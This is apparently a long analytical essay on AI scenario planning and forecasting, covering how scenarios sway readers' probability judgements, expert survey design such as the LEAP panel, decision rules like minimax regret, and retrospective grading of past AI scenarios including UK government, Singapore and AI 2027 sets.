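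The experts were asked what the port should actually do over the next 30 years, not what would suit the scenario. The scenarios were handed out at random, so the one an expert received was no evidence of which future was more likely, yet it influenced their advice. The article doesn't report whether this influence had disappeared by the end of the day, when everyone had seen all the scenarios. An organisation that shows its staff only the most dramatic of several AI scenarios should expect a similar effect on their recommendations.

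Chermack and colleagues, including Schoemaker and Phadnis, still wrote in 2026 that scenarios can help compensate for overconfidence and lead to more flexible strategies. The workshops support the claim about flexibility, but Phadnis's own results do not support the claim about overconfidence.

### Openness and accuracy

The two groups of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Someone can leave a workshop more open to alternatives but worse at judging how likely they are. Schoemaker measured the width of ranges, Meissner and Wulf measured how much wording swayed people, and Phadnis and colleagues measured changes in advice. These measures mostly reflect openness to alternatives. Tversky and Kahneman checked whether probabilities obeyed a basic rule, and Tetlock also compared them with what happened.

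Both effects may have the same cause, which is that a story makes a possibility easier to imagine. Whether this improves a forecast depends on where the person started. With the squared-error score used for forecasts, where lower is better, the expected score for a forecast *f* of an event with true probability *p* is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Nobody can avoid the first part, but the second is a penalty for giving the wrong probability. Suppose a scenario raises someone's estimate from 5% to 20%. This change reduces the penalty from 0.0225 to zero if the true probability is 20%, but increases it from 0.0016 to 0.0361 if the true probability is 1%.

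There is evidence that forecasters' initial estimates can be too high or too low. According to CXO Advisory's notes on Tetlock's book, his forecasters tended to overestimate the probability of rare events, and experts did this more than well-read amateurs. Vivid stories about rare events would make that worse. But forecasters have sometimes far underestimated AI progress. AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters in 2021 had expected. A scenario that made them take early success more seriously would have improved their forecasts.

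The inflated probabilities matter less when people use scenarios only to stress-test a plan. The college that trains bookkeepers can ask whether its courses would survive in each future without deciding which future is most likely. The inflation matters much more when researchers report what participants expect. In the British workshops, some participants called the scenario about job losses inevitable after reading and discussing a summary of it. They may have already thought so, but asking them the same question before they saw the summary would have helped to show whether they did.

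Researchers can also ask a separate group how likely the outcome is without telling them a story, and ask participants to divide 100% among all the alternatives. Methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios use more elaborate versions of these checks.

### Experiments on readers of AI scenarios

Few experiments have tested how reading AI scenarios changes lay people's beliefs. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly used arguments, very short descriptions or unusual groups of readers.

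The clearest change came from a public talk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with Kestin and the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

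Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. This is consistent with people being easier to influence when they know less, but there was no control group, and people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The audience also heard arguments and evidence, so the increase may not be due to imagining a future alone.

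In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned 111 AI professionals to read one of four passages and had them rate nine statements about AI before and after reading. One passage was a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and another was an ordinary news article about AI that served as a baseline. This design is better for separating a story's effect from the effect of answering twice. However, with about 28 people per group, the study could detect only large differences, and the passages differed in author and argument as well as vividness.

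In a much smaller experiment, described in the LessWrong post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being the American president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. Imagining this crisis may have raised their estimates, but with about 21 people in each group, chance could easily explain the difference. If the effect is real, imagining a scenario can make its opposite seem more likely, perhaps because people think about how to prevent the crisis.

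Some beliefs hardly change when people read about a possible future. In an experiment reported by UC Merced, respondents in March 2024 read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group received no date. Those who read that the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. The vignettes were brief predictions with no characters or chain of events, so the result may reflect the effect of dates more than the effect of stories.

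Newer studies come closer to what scenario researchers need. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), some participants read about an AI tool and imagined how it might cause harm, while others read a description of a failure. Both groups then judged how likely a consequence was. But the first group judged consequences they had thought of themselves, so any difference between the groups could come from the kind of consequence rather than from imagining it. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment run in June 2026, randomly assigned people to one of three video conditions and measured their expectations about jobs and income and whether they signed up for training.

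A direct test would randomly assign lay people to receive no scenario, one AI scenario or a contrasting set. Everyone would estimate the likelihood of the same outcomes and list any others they could think of, then repeat both tasks a month later. Researchers would use the lists to measure openness and, once the outcomes were known, check which group's estimates were most accurate. If estimates typically vary by about 25 percentage points between people, researchers would need roughly 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point change, which is about the size of the change at Harvard.

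## Using AI scenarios with and without probabilities

A vivid scenario can distort people's sense of how likely it is, so scenario writers have to decide whether to publish probabilities. Some think a figure would mislead readers, while others think readers will guess the probability anyway and that experts should estimate it for them.

### The dispute over emissions scenarios

The best-known version of this argument is about climate change. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100 without saying which were more likely. Its scientists used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that a government can't sensibly decide how much to spend on avoiding 5.8°C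 of warming without knowing how likely that is. He argued that if the experts wouldn't estimate the probabilities, users who knew less would do it themselves.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of many physical events from repeated measurements, but emissions depend on the choices of people and governments, and the century can't be repeated to measure how often those choices would differ. In their view, probabilities supplied by experts would be opinions that could be mistaken for measurements.

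In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin think scenario planners have paid too little attention to discomfort, since a scenario can be useful for disturbing its readers. Assigning it a low probability would give those readers an easy excuse to ignore it.

The Government Office for Science left likelihood out of its 2026 AI scenarios because, it argued, more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Its key findings still include judgements about the likelihood of single trends. For example, the office expects a few companies to continue dominating the most advanced AI, and says that systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030. Judging single trends but not whole scenarios is reasonable, because a trend is much easier to define.

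Schneider was right that users would make their own judgements. When the Department of Health and Social Care dropped the British scenarios in which AI falls short, it in effect treated them as too unlikely to plan for. Its judgement may have been as good as an expert's, but outsiders can't check it because nobody stated a probability.

### What probabilities require

The probabilities of a set of scenarios should add up to 100% only if no two can both happen and together they cover every possible outcome. Most sets of scenarios meet neither condition.

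The British scenarios overlap by design. The Government Office for Science calls them "not mutually exclusive" and says that the real future will contain elements of each and could move from one to another. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that Britain will go through something like "Slow Burn" before the end of 2030, and a 40% chance that it will go through something like "Augmented Growth". If there is a 15% chance of both, one after the other, the chance of at least one is

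40% + 40% − 15% = 65%.

Simply adding the two figures would give 80%, because it counts the futures that contain both scenarios twice.

The five scenarios also cover only five of the 15,625 combinations that the office's scoring scales allow, and each has a detailed story. By the conjunction rule, the chance that any of these stories comes true in every detail is close to zero. An official who gave the five scenarios probabilities adding up to 100% would be claiming that nothing else could happen.

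Scenario builders can fix this by assigning probabilities to ranges instead of stories. The three levels of AI capability in the British set are close to being such ranges, but they leave a gap. At the first level, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, and at the second it matches most people at most of them. AI that matched most people at about half of these tasks would fit neither level. Someone would have to set exact boundaries and decide how to measure AI capability against them.

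The yes-or-no questions used by the Centre for Future Generations avoid this problem because every possible world has exactly one set of answers. However, the centre's five storylines cover only a few of those sets. Covering the rest would require a sixth option, "anything else", which might well be the most likely.

Researchers can also ask which scenario the actual future will resemble most. Every possible future then belongs to one scenario, even if it resembles none of them closely. A scenario's probability becomes the chance that the future will be more like it than like the others, rather than the chance that the story itself will come true.

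### An expert panel and three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, took the closest-match approach in a summer 2025 survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

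Participants read three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people were using it that way. The full text runs to several pages and includes details such as these:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half the jobs that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
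| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Good enough to publish after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee slowly, with occasional help | Make coffee as fast as most people, in any American home | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

Murphy and colleagues asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Although the survey did not ask how likely each scenario was, they first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

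Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the arithmetic, and the following invented example uses the same reasoning. Two experts have very different beliefs about rapid progress but should give the same answer:

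| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 23% | 5% |
| Panelists who will say "rapid" if it happens | 90% | 80% |
| Panelists who will say "rapid" if it doesn't | 3% | 20% |
| Expected share saying "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

For the second expert, the sum is (0.05 × 80%) + (0.95 × 20%) = 23%. This expert thinks rapid progress is very unlikely, but expects a fifth of the panel to judge that it happened even if it did not. Readers cannot infer either belief from the 23%.

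The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. According to titotal, it uses squared error, which rewards giving the expected share. If it used absolute error, the first expert should answer 3%, the share in the more likely case. Few people would think about this during a long survey. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too. If so, the average mixes answers to different questions.

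The institute corrected its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. It also defended the question, arguing that researchers can score a prediction about the panel's vote in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast AI has progressed. Ezra Karger, a coauthor, added that the paper's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so this question has little effect on them. Both points are fair, but the scenario question was the closest the survey came to asking what most readers want to know. titotal would have asked that directly and added a second question that could be scored.

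Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. Participants who expected less from AI had no way to say so, and the choice of scenarios may have influenced what they considered normal. One of the paper's authors replied that these participants could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that a fuller range of scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Some participants thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

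Bouchard put the chance that the slow scenario's abilities would arrive by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. That estimate now looks much too low, at least for programming. By February 2026, leading systems could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours. Bouchard had better reason to doubt the scenario's robots.

The general worry about wording is well founded. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the same institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference. The paper's author replied that this is a particular problem with very low probabilities. That is probably true, but many of the AI scenarios people care about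 most are thought to have low probabilities.

### How the public's answers differed

The public predicted that 26% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, while the experts predicted 23% and the superforecasters 14%. The public usually expected less progress than the experts did. Across 68 forecasts in the first three surveys, it expected less in 71% of cases and more in only 21%. For instance, the median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

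This question is poor evidence that the public expects rapid progress. The public may have expected faster progress on this one question, but there are simpler explanations that the question can't rule out. Someone with no opinion might give each of three scenarios about a third, and the public's 26% is the closest of the three averages to that. With five scenarios, the same person might have said 20%. Members of the public were also predicting how AI experts would vote, and may have assumed that experts are enthusiasts.

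### The 2026 update

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports a survey from April and May. It repeats a question from the first survey, about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, but doesn't update the 23% and 28%.

The average expert gave a 35% chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it will matter as much as agriculture, and 11% that it will compare with the rise of humans. The last two total 35%, up from 32% in 2025. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their expectations the most and the public hardly changed theirs.

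Respondents to this question give probabilities directly, and its levels are mutually exclusive. However, the institute considers it too subjective to score. A question that shows what experts believe may therefore be impossible to check, which is why titotal wanted both kinds of question.

The institute came closer to doing both with a new question, which asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, at some time before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all their non-physical work. The median expert said 80% and, assuming the panel does agree, expected that to happen by 2050. This is still a prediction about the panel's votes, but the answer is at least a probability.

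Good wording doesn't guarantee a good estimate. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three earlier tests. The panel also underestimated progress. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, but models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

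These errors support Grübler and Nakicenovic's warning about false precision. But because the forecasts gave figures, people can discover that they were consistently too low and adjust for it, which is not possible with scenarios described only as plausible.

### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

Forecasters can also use a scenario without saying how likely it is. In a conditional forecast, they assume that one event happens and then estimate the probability of a later outcome. This can show where people actually disagree.

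In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times faster before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.

| Median probability of a threefold speed-up | Specialists | Superforecasters |
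|---|---|---|
| With no assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5, so most of their disagreement seems to have been about whether such AI would arrive, rather than how it would affect AI research. Good results on a test of day-long research tasks had much less effect as a condition, because many participants already expected them and so had little reason to change their estimates.

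The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. The specialists' median forecast was above 18% for each of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling in a year and an increased risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even under the assumption that AI progress became ten times faster.

One reason may be that people imagined different worlds. Specialists generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split. A scenario would help by describing the rest of the world, so that everyone forecast the same thing. But a more detailed scenario is less likely to happen as written, and nobody can score a conditional forecast if the condition never comes true. METR treats the results as suggestive because there were only 18 participants.

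The institute later used its slow and rapid scenarios as conditions for the whole panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median expert forecasts:

| | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

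A police force can plan for both levels of cybercrime without deciding which scenario is more likely, but calculating an overall probability of catastrophe requires a probability for each scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, with chances of 75% and 25%, and the probability of catastrophe were 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, the overall probability would be (0.75 × 2%) + (0.25 × 10%) = 4%.

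The table doesn't show that speeding up AI would make the risk five times as high, because forecasters may have taken into account that a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or a worse rivalry between countries. Rapid progress could bring large benefits too. In the panel's next survey, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

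### Questions that show which scenario is arriving

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed another way to combine scenarios with forecasts. Scenario planners can imagine distant futures but can't tell which one the world is heading for. Forecasters can accurately answer precise questions about the near future, but those questions may seem irrelevant to the decisions a government faces. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested writing a set of short-term questions for each scenario, with answers that would indicate whether the world was moving toward it.

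Suppose a ministry has one slow and one fast scenario and treats them as the only possibilities. It picks a test of AI's programming ability and judges that AI has an 80% chance of passing by the end of next year if the world is on the fast path, but only 20% if it is on the slow one. Forecasters then put the overall chance of a pass at 60%. If *x* is the probability of the fast scenario,

0.8*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.6, so *x* ≈ 0.67.

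If AI passes, the fast scenario's probability rises to 0.8 × 0.67 ÷ 0.6, or about 89%. If it fails, the probability drops to about 33%.

The result depends heavily on the ministry's two judgements. If it had chosen 90% and 40%, the same forecast would have implied only a 40% chance of the fast scenario. This is one reason to use several questions. Another is that test scores are easy to check but are weak evidence about public trust or international politics, which may matter more to the ministry.

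Such questions can give results quickly. In its spring 2026 survey, the institute asked experts to predict the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours. A planner who had tied a scenario of slow progress to this measure would have had good reason to give that scenario less weight within three weeks.

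### Choosing a policy by regret

Officials can also compare policies without probabilities. One method is to calculate regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy for that scenario. In this invented example, a government chooses how to help office workers. The first number in each cell is a score out of 10 for the policy's benefits after costs, and the number in brackets is the regret.

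| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present programmes | 10 (0) | 4 (5) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Expand training | 7 (3) | 9 (0) | 3 (5) | 5 |
| Expand unemployment insurance | 4 (6) | 7 (2) | 8 (0) | 6 |

If progress is rapid, for example, insurance scores 8 and training scores 3, so a government that chose training would have a regret of 5. Training has the smallest maximum regret, so a government that wants to avoid a serious mistake would choose it. A government that cared only about the worst score would choose insurance, which never scores below 4.

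Both rules avoid probabilities, but their results depend heavily on which scenarios are included. If the government drops the slow scenario, as the health department in effect did, the largest regret for insurance falls to 2 and insurance becomes the best choice. An extreme scenario counts as much as a likely one, so someone still has to judge which scenarios belong in the table.

An odder weakness of the regret rule is that adding a policy the government rejects can change its choice between the other two. Suppose an adviser adds a basic income that scores 10 if progress is rapid and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 10, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best score under rapid progress from 8 to 10, which raises the largest regret for training to 7. The government now chooses insurance, whose largest regret is 6.

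The government can choose more sensibly with a rough idea of the probabilities. If slow and moderate progress are equally likely, insurance has a higher average score than training only when the chance of rapid progress is above one in three. The government doesn't need to know whether that chance is 10% or 25%, because training is the better choice in both cases. People who disagree about the exact figure may well agree on whether it is above or below a threshold.

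### Working backward from two futures

Real policymakers rarely have scores like these. At the workshop that Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust held in Washington on July 29 and 30, 2026, the 46 participants relied on discussion and voting. About a third came from industry, including leading AI companies, and most of the others came from trade unions and civil society. They worked with two scenarios for 2030. In "Slow", disruption is gradual, and people lose working hours or have less steady incomes. In "Fast", jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear. Small groups then worked backward from the scenarios to identify actions worth starting in 2026 in either case. They revised the organisers' list of proposals and voted for the most promising.

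Groups discussing the United States favoured taxes on the wealth AI creates, more collective bargaining, broader unemployment insurance, and training through community colleges and apprenticeships. They also wanted to expand public services that don't depend on having a job. Groups discussing the rest of the world favoured open AI models trained on local data and worker protections in government contracts for AI.

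The two scenarios helped reveal a disagreement about training. American groups generally prioritised it in both futures, while the global groups thought it suited "Slow" better and preferred public investment and social protection in "Fast". With only one scenario, the global groups might not have noticed that their support for training depended on the speed of change.

The votes are weaker evidence that the proposals would work in both futures, because they measured which proposals participants found promising, not how each would perform in each scenario. Unions have long wanted more collective bargaining and would probably have voted for it without any AI scenario. Many participants doubted that the proposals were large enough for "Fast", so some may be worth having in both futures but inadequate in that one. Although the organisers had said that neither scenario was a prediction, participants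 still disagreed about how likely each one was.

To get around that disagreement, some groups proposed that governments agree in advance on trigger points that would automatically start a response, such as more generous unemployment insurance. The government in the regret table could then begin with training and add insurance if a measure of job losses passed an agreed level. It would not have to predict the speed of AI progress, but it would have to choose a measure that moved early enough. Other participants objected that governments have usually built such policies only after a crisis forced them to.

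## How past AI scenarios compare with what happened

People who publish a set of scenarios claim that it covers the futures its users should prepare for, and readers can check that claim once the years in question arrive. A single scenario that fails to come true isn't a mistake, because scenario builders don't offer it as a prediction.

### How to assess a set of scenarios

An assessor lists every observable detail in the scenarios, such as a law, a share of jobs or a date, and checks whether events fell within the range the scenarios covered. The assessor then judges whether that range was narrow enough to be useful.

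Suppose three scenarios written in 2016 had AI reading 5%, 40% and 90% of a hospital's scans by 2026. If the true figure is 45%, it falls within the scenarios' range, but so would almost any other figure. A set that ran only from 20% to 40% would have missed the true figure, but it would have been much more useful to the hospital in deciding how many radiologists to train.

Forecasters can score a range on both width and accuracy. For a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time, a common score is the range's width plus 20 points for every point by which the outcome missed it, and lower scores are better. If the true figure is 45%, a range 85 points wide that contains it scores 85, while a range of 20% to 40% scores 20 + (20 × 5) = 120. If the true figure is 42%, the narrow range scores 60 and does better. Scenario builders don't say how often events should fall inside their range,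 so an assessor can't apply this rule and has to judge the width less formally.

The claims that every scenario in a set shares are the most revealing to compare with what happened. If AI spreads through schools in all of them, for example, a lasting ban on AI in schools would clearly prove the set wrong. But if unemployment soars in one scenario and hardly moves in another, the set can't be wrong about unemployment.

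### The British scenarios three years later

GO-Science set its 2023 scenarios in 2030, so they can't be fully assessed until then, but some of their claims could be proved wrong sooner. AI systems are unlikely to lose abilities they already have, so a scenario is out of date once AI systems exceed the level of ability it describes for 2030. Investment, trust and cooperation can still rise or fall before then, so claims about them are harder to judge early.

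| Uncertainty | Scores for 2030 in the five scenarios | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1, 3, 4, 5, 5 | Already past the lowest scenario |
| Open access | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | Between the two groups of scores |
| Safety | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 | Hard to score |
| Use | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | Inside the range |
| Cooperation | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | Inside the range |

In "AI Disappoints", AI systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and usually need close human oversight. Leading systems had already gone beyond this by February 2026, when they could finish 12-hour software tasks about half the time. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October, AI had also solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Investors in the scenario lose interest in AI and turn to fusion energy and quantum computing.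 But the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science.

The scenario's description of the economy has been much more accurate. It describes marginal gains in productivity and little effect on most jobs, and Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far. But in the scenario this is because the technology is unreliable, whereas the real systems are capable and their economic effects are lagging behind. An official who relied on the scenario would have been roughly right about the labour market in 2026, but for the wrong reason, and might have expected the effects to stay small.

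All five scenarios score either 1 or 5 on open access, so the best AI is either tightly controlled or available to anyone. None of them describes the situation in 2026, which falls between these extremes. A few companies dominate the most advanced AI, while people can freely download strong models just behind it, many of them Chinese.

The cooperation described in the scenarios also loosely matches what happened. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* cites AI summits in Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026, and a new United Nations dialogue on governing AI, but notes that the summits still rely on informal structures and each host's choice of agenda. Meanwhile, American policy shifted from safety towards growth.

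Incidents are the hardest part of the scenarios to judge. In the "AI 'Wild West'" scenario, the volume of fraud and other misuse overwhelms the authorities, but the Government Office for Science didn't say how much misuse that would take. It cites a 2025 finding by the AI company Anthropic that AI systems could substantially increase the risk of severe misuse. A fair test of the scenario would instead need counts of the harm people actually did with AI.

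### Turning points and the width of the range

The 2023 set also lists turning points for 2025, which are easier to check. In "AI 'Wild West'", companies in authoritarian states start selling capable AI services worldwide at competitive prices. In January 2025, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system that cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent on theirs. This is a good match, but the report is dated January 2024 and came out in April 2025, so outsiders have to trust that nobody revised the text in between.

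DeepSeek also partly fits "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where open-source developers learn to manage with less computing power after a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. "AI Disappoints" describes an "AI bust" and a brief financial crisis in 2025, neither of which happened. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow, specialised systems, but in reality the leading companies kept building general ones. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", competition between companies produces rapid progress, which was correct but a fairly safe guess in 2023.

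Events have therefore matched parts of several scenarios at once, as the builders said they would. That caveat is sensible, but it makes the set very hard to contradict. The scores cover all five levels for capability, access and safety, four of the five for use, and three of the five for cooperation. These ranges include 1,500 (5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3) of the 3,125 possible combinations, so a future picked at random would have a 48% chance of falling inside the range on every axis.

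A stricter test is to measure how close events came to any one scenario. Suppose an assessor gives late 2026 a 4 for capability, 3 for access, 3 for safety, 3 for use and 2 for cooperation. The closest scenario, measured by the sum of the differences on each axis, is "AI 'Wild West'", 4 points away. If the assessor scores access as 2 instead, the closest is "AI Disrupts the Workforce", also 4 points away. A one-point change in a debatable score therefore changes which scenario is closest, and neither is very close.

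The five scenarios share a few claims that could prove wrong by 2030. In all of them, the public sector uses advanced AI less than large companies do, and highly skilled people use it more than others. If British hospitals and councils overtake big business, all five will have been wrong on an important point. But the scenario builders derived these levels of AI use from the stories and never defined "medium low", so people could still dispute the result.

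When the Government Office for Science replaced the set in June 2026, it cited the rapid growth in AI's abilities, investment and use, as well as DeepSeek's release and the change in American policy. The Office now defines capability by how AI compares with people at cognitive tasks, because details of particular models could soon be outdated. It also moved limits on chips and data from the access axis to the capability axis, where they have a more direct effect. The new set also rules out a standstill, which is an improvement because it makes the set more informative and means that it could turn out to be wrong.

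### Twelve versions of Singapore in 2026

The year 2026 has already arrived for another set. The Institute of Policy Studies' *Action Plan Singapore* (2017) reports on workshops that this Singapore think tank held in August and September 2016. NUS News' *IPS report* (2017) describes the roughly 100 participants as academics, civil servants and private-sector leaders, so most of them were not lay people. Three groups each built four scenarios by the two-by-two method:

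| Group | First uncertainty | Second uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Do Singaporeans embrace AI or protect themselves from it? | Does innovation come from a shared "Hive Mind" or from diversity? |
| Skills | Does AI close career paths or open new ones? | Do employers value credentials or proven abilities? |
| Longevity | Do people spend their longer lives in good or poor health? | Does the state or the community make decisions about health care? |

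Two of the three groups used AI as an axis in 2016, an impressive choice six years before ChatGPT. Singapore has largely taken the "embrace" side. *Economic Strategy Review 2026* (Tan, 2026) describes a national review that encourages workers to learn about AI and prepare for jobs that combine it with human skills.

The stories set AI's effects much too early. In one, an AI system teaches every pupil in Singapore directly by 2020, and 99.5% pass their primary school exam. In another, a bank replaces a financial adviser with AI, and angry voters use the 2020 election to win restrictions on the technology. In a third, a machine takes over a lawyer's job in 2022, while hospitals need fewer radiologists because software reads the scans. None of this happened on schedule. The participants correctly predicted that AI would affect highly educated workers as well as those with fewer skills.

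The institute's report is also inconsistent about timing. In its stories, AI displaces professionals between 2018 and 2022, but one of its strategies assumes that AI's impact probably won't come until after 2026. The participants found it hard to imagine the full impact of AI, so they widened their strategies to cover existing businesses such as Uber and Airbnb.

Nobody can score the "Hive Mind" axis, because it didn't exclude any outcome. An assessor in 2026 could find evidence for both unity and diversity. The report acknowledges that the two could coexist, and explains that the method needed opposites.

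None of the six axes covered a pandemic or a war, yet COVID-19 dominated the 2020 election. In June 2026, the same institute held a dialogue on Singapore's response to that year's Iran war. According to the Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Update Issue June 2026* (2026), the speakers discussed energy security and economic fragmentation. The innovation group had listed scarce energy and a more closed world economy among its uncertainties in 2016, but ranked others higher.

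The same thing happened with immigration. The Online Citizen's *Are we looking at a future Singapore with Singaporeans being the minority* criticized the scenarios in 2017 for missing the "obvious" issue of foreign workers. But the skills group had asked whether Singapore would develop local talent or import it, and didn't choose that question as an axis. In both cases the participants had thought of the issue but left it out of the framework because they had to settle on two axes. The institute could have kept the discarded uncertainties and checked them every year with very little effort.

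### Scoring a single story

A dated narrative is easier to score than a set of scenarios because it follows one path. If a company earns $18 billion in a certain year of the narrative, there is no alternative scenario in which it earns less. A long narrative is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, by the conjunction rule, so scorers grade its parts separately.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. It describes each year from 2022 as realistically as he could, which makes it closer to a forecast than a scenario. It anticipated the popularity of chatbots and the arrival of AI assistants by 2026. It predicted that AI would match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero was already competing with strong human players in November 2022.

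Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* (April 2025) is more detailed. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) say in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they deliberately filled the scenario with claims that events could prove false. The table combines some of their results with a later comparison by Todd.

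| Claim | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events overall were moving at 65% of the story's pace, so what takes 13 months in the story would take 20 in reality. The story's final stage runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay that stage further.

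The estimate depends on how the scorer combines the parts. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, which they considered a worse measure, they got 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They also rated most of the story's qualitative claims favorably, but some were easy to get right, such as the claim that people would share funny stories about AI agents bungling tasks.

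Over the following months, the authors repeatedly revised their views:

- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Progress in AI coding had been faster than they expected.
- In August, the AI Futures Project, their research group, put the pace at 70% to 90%.
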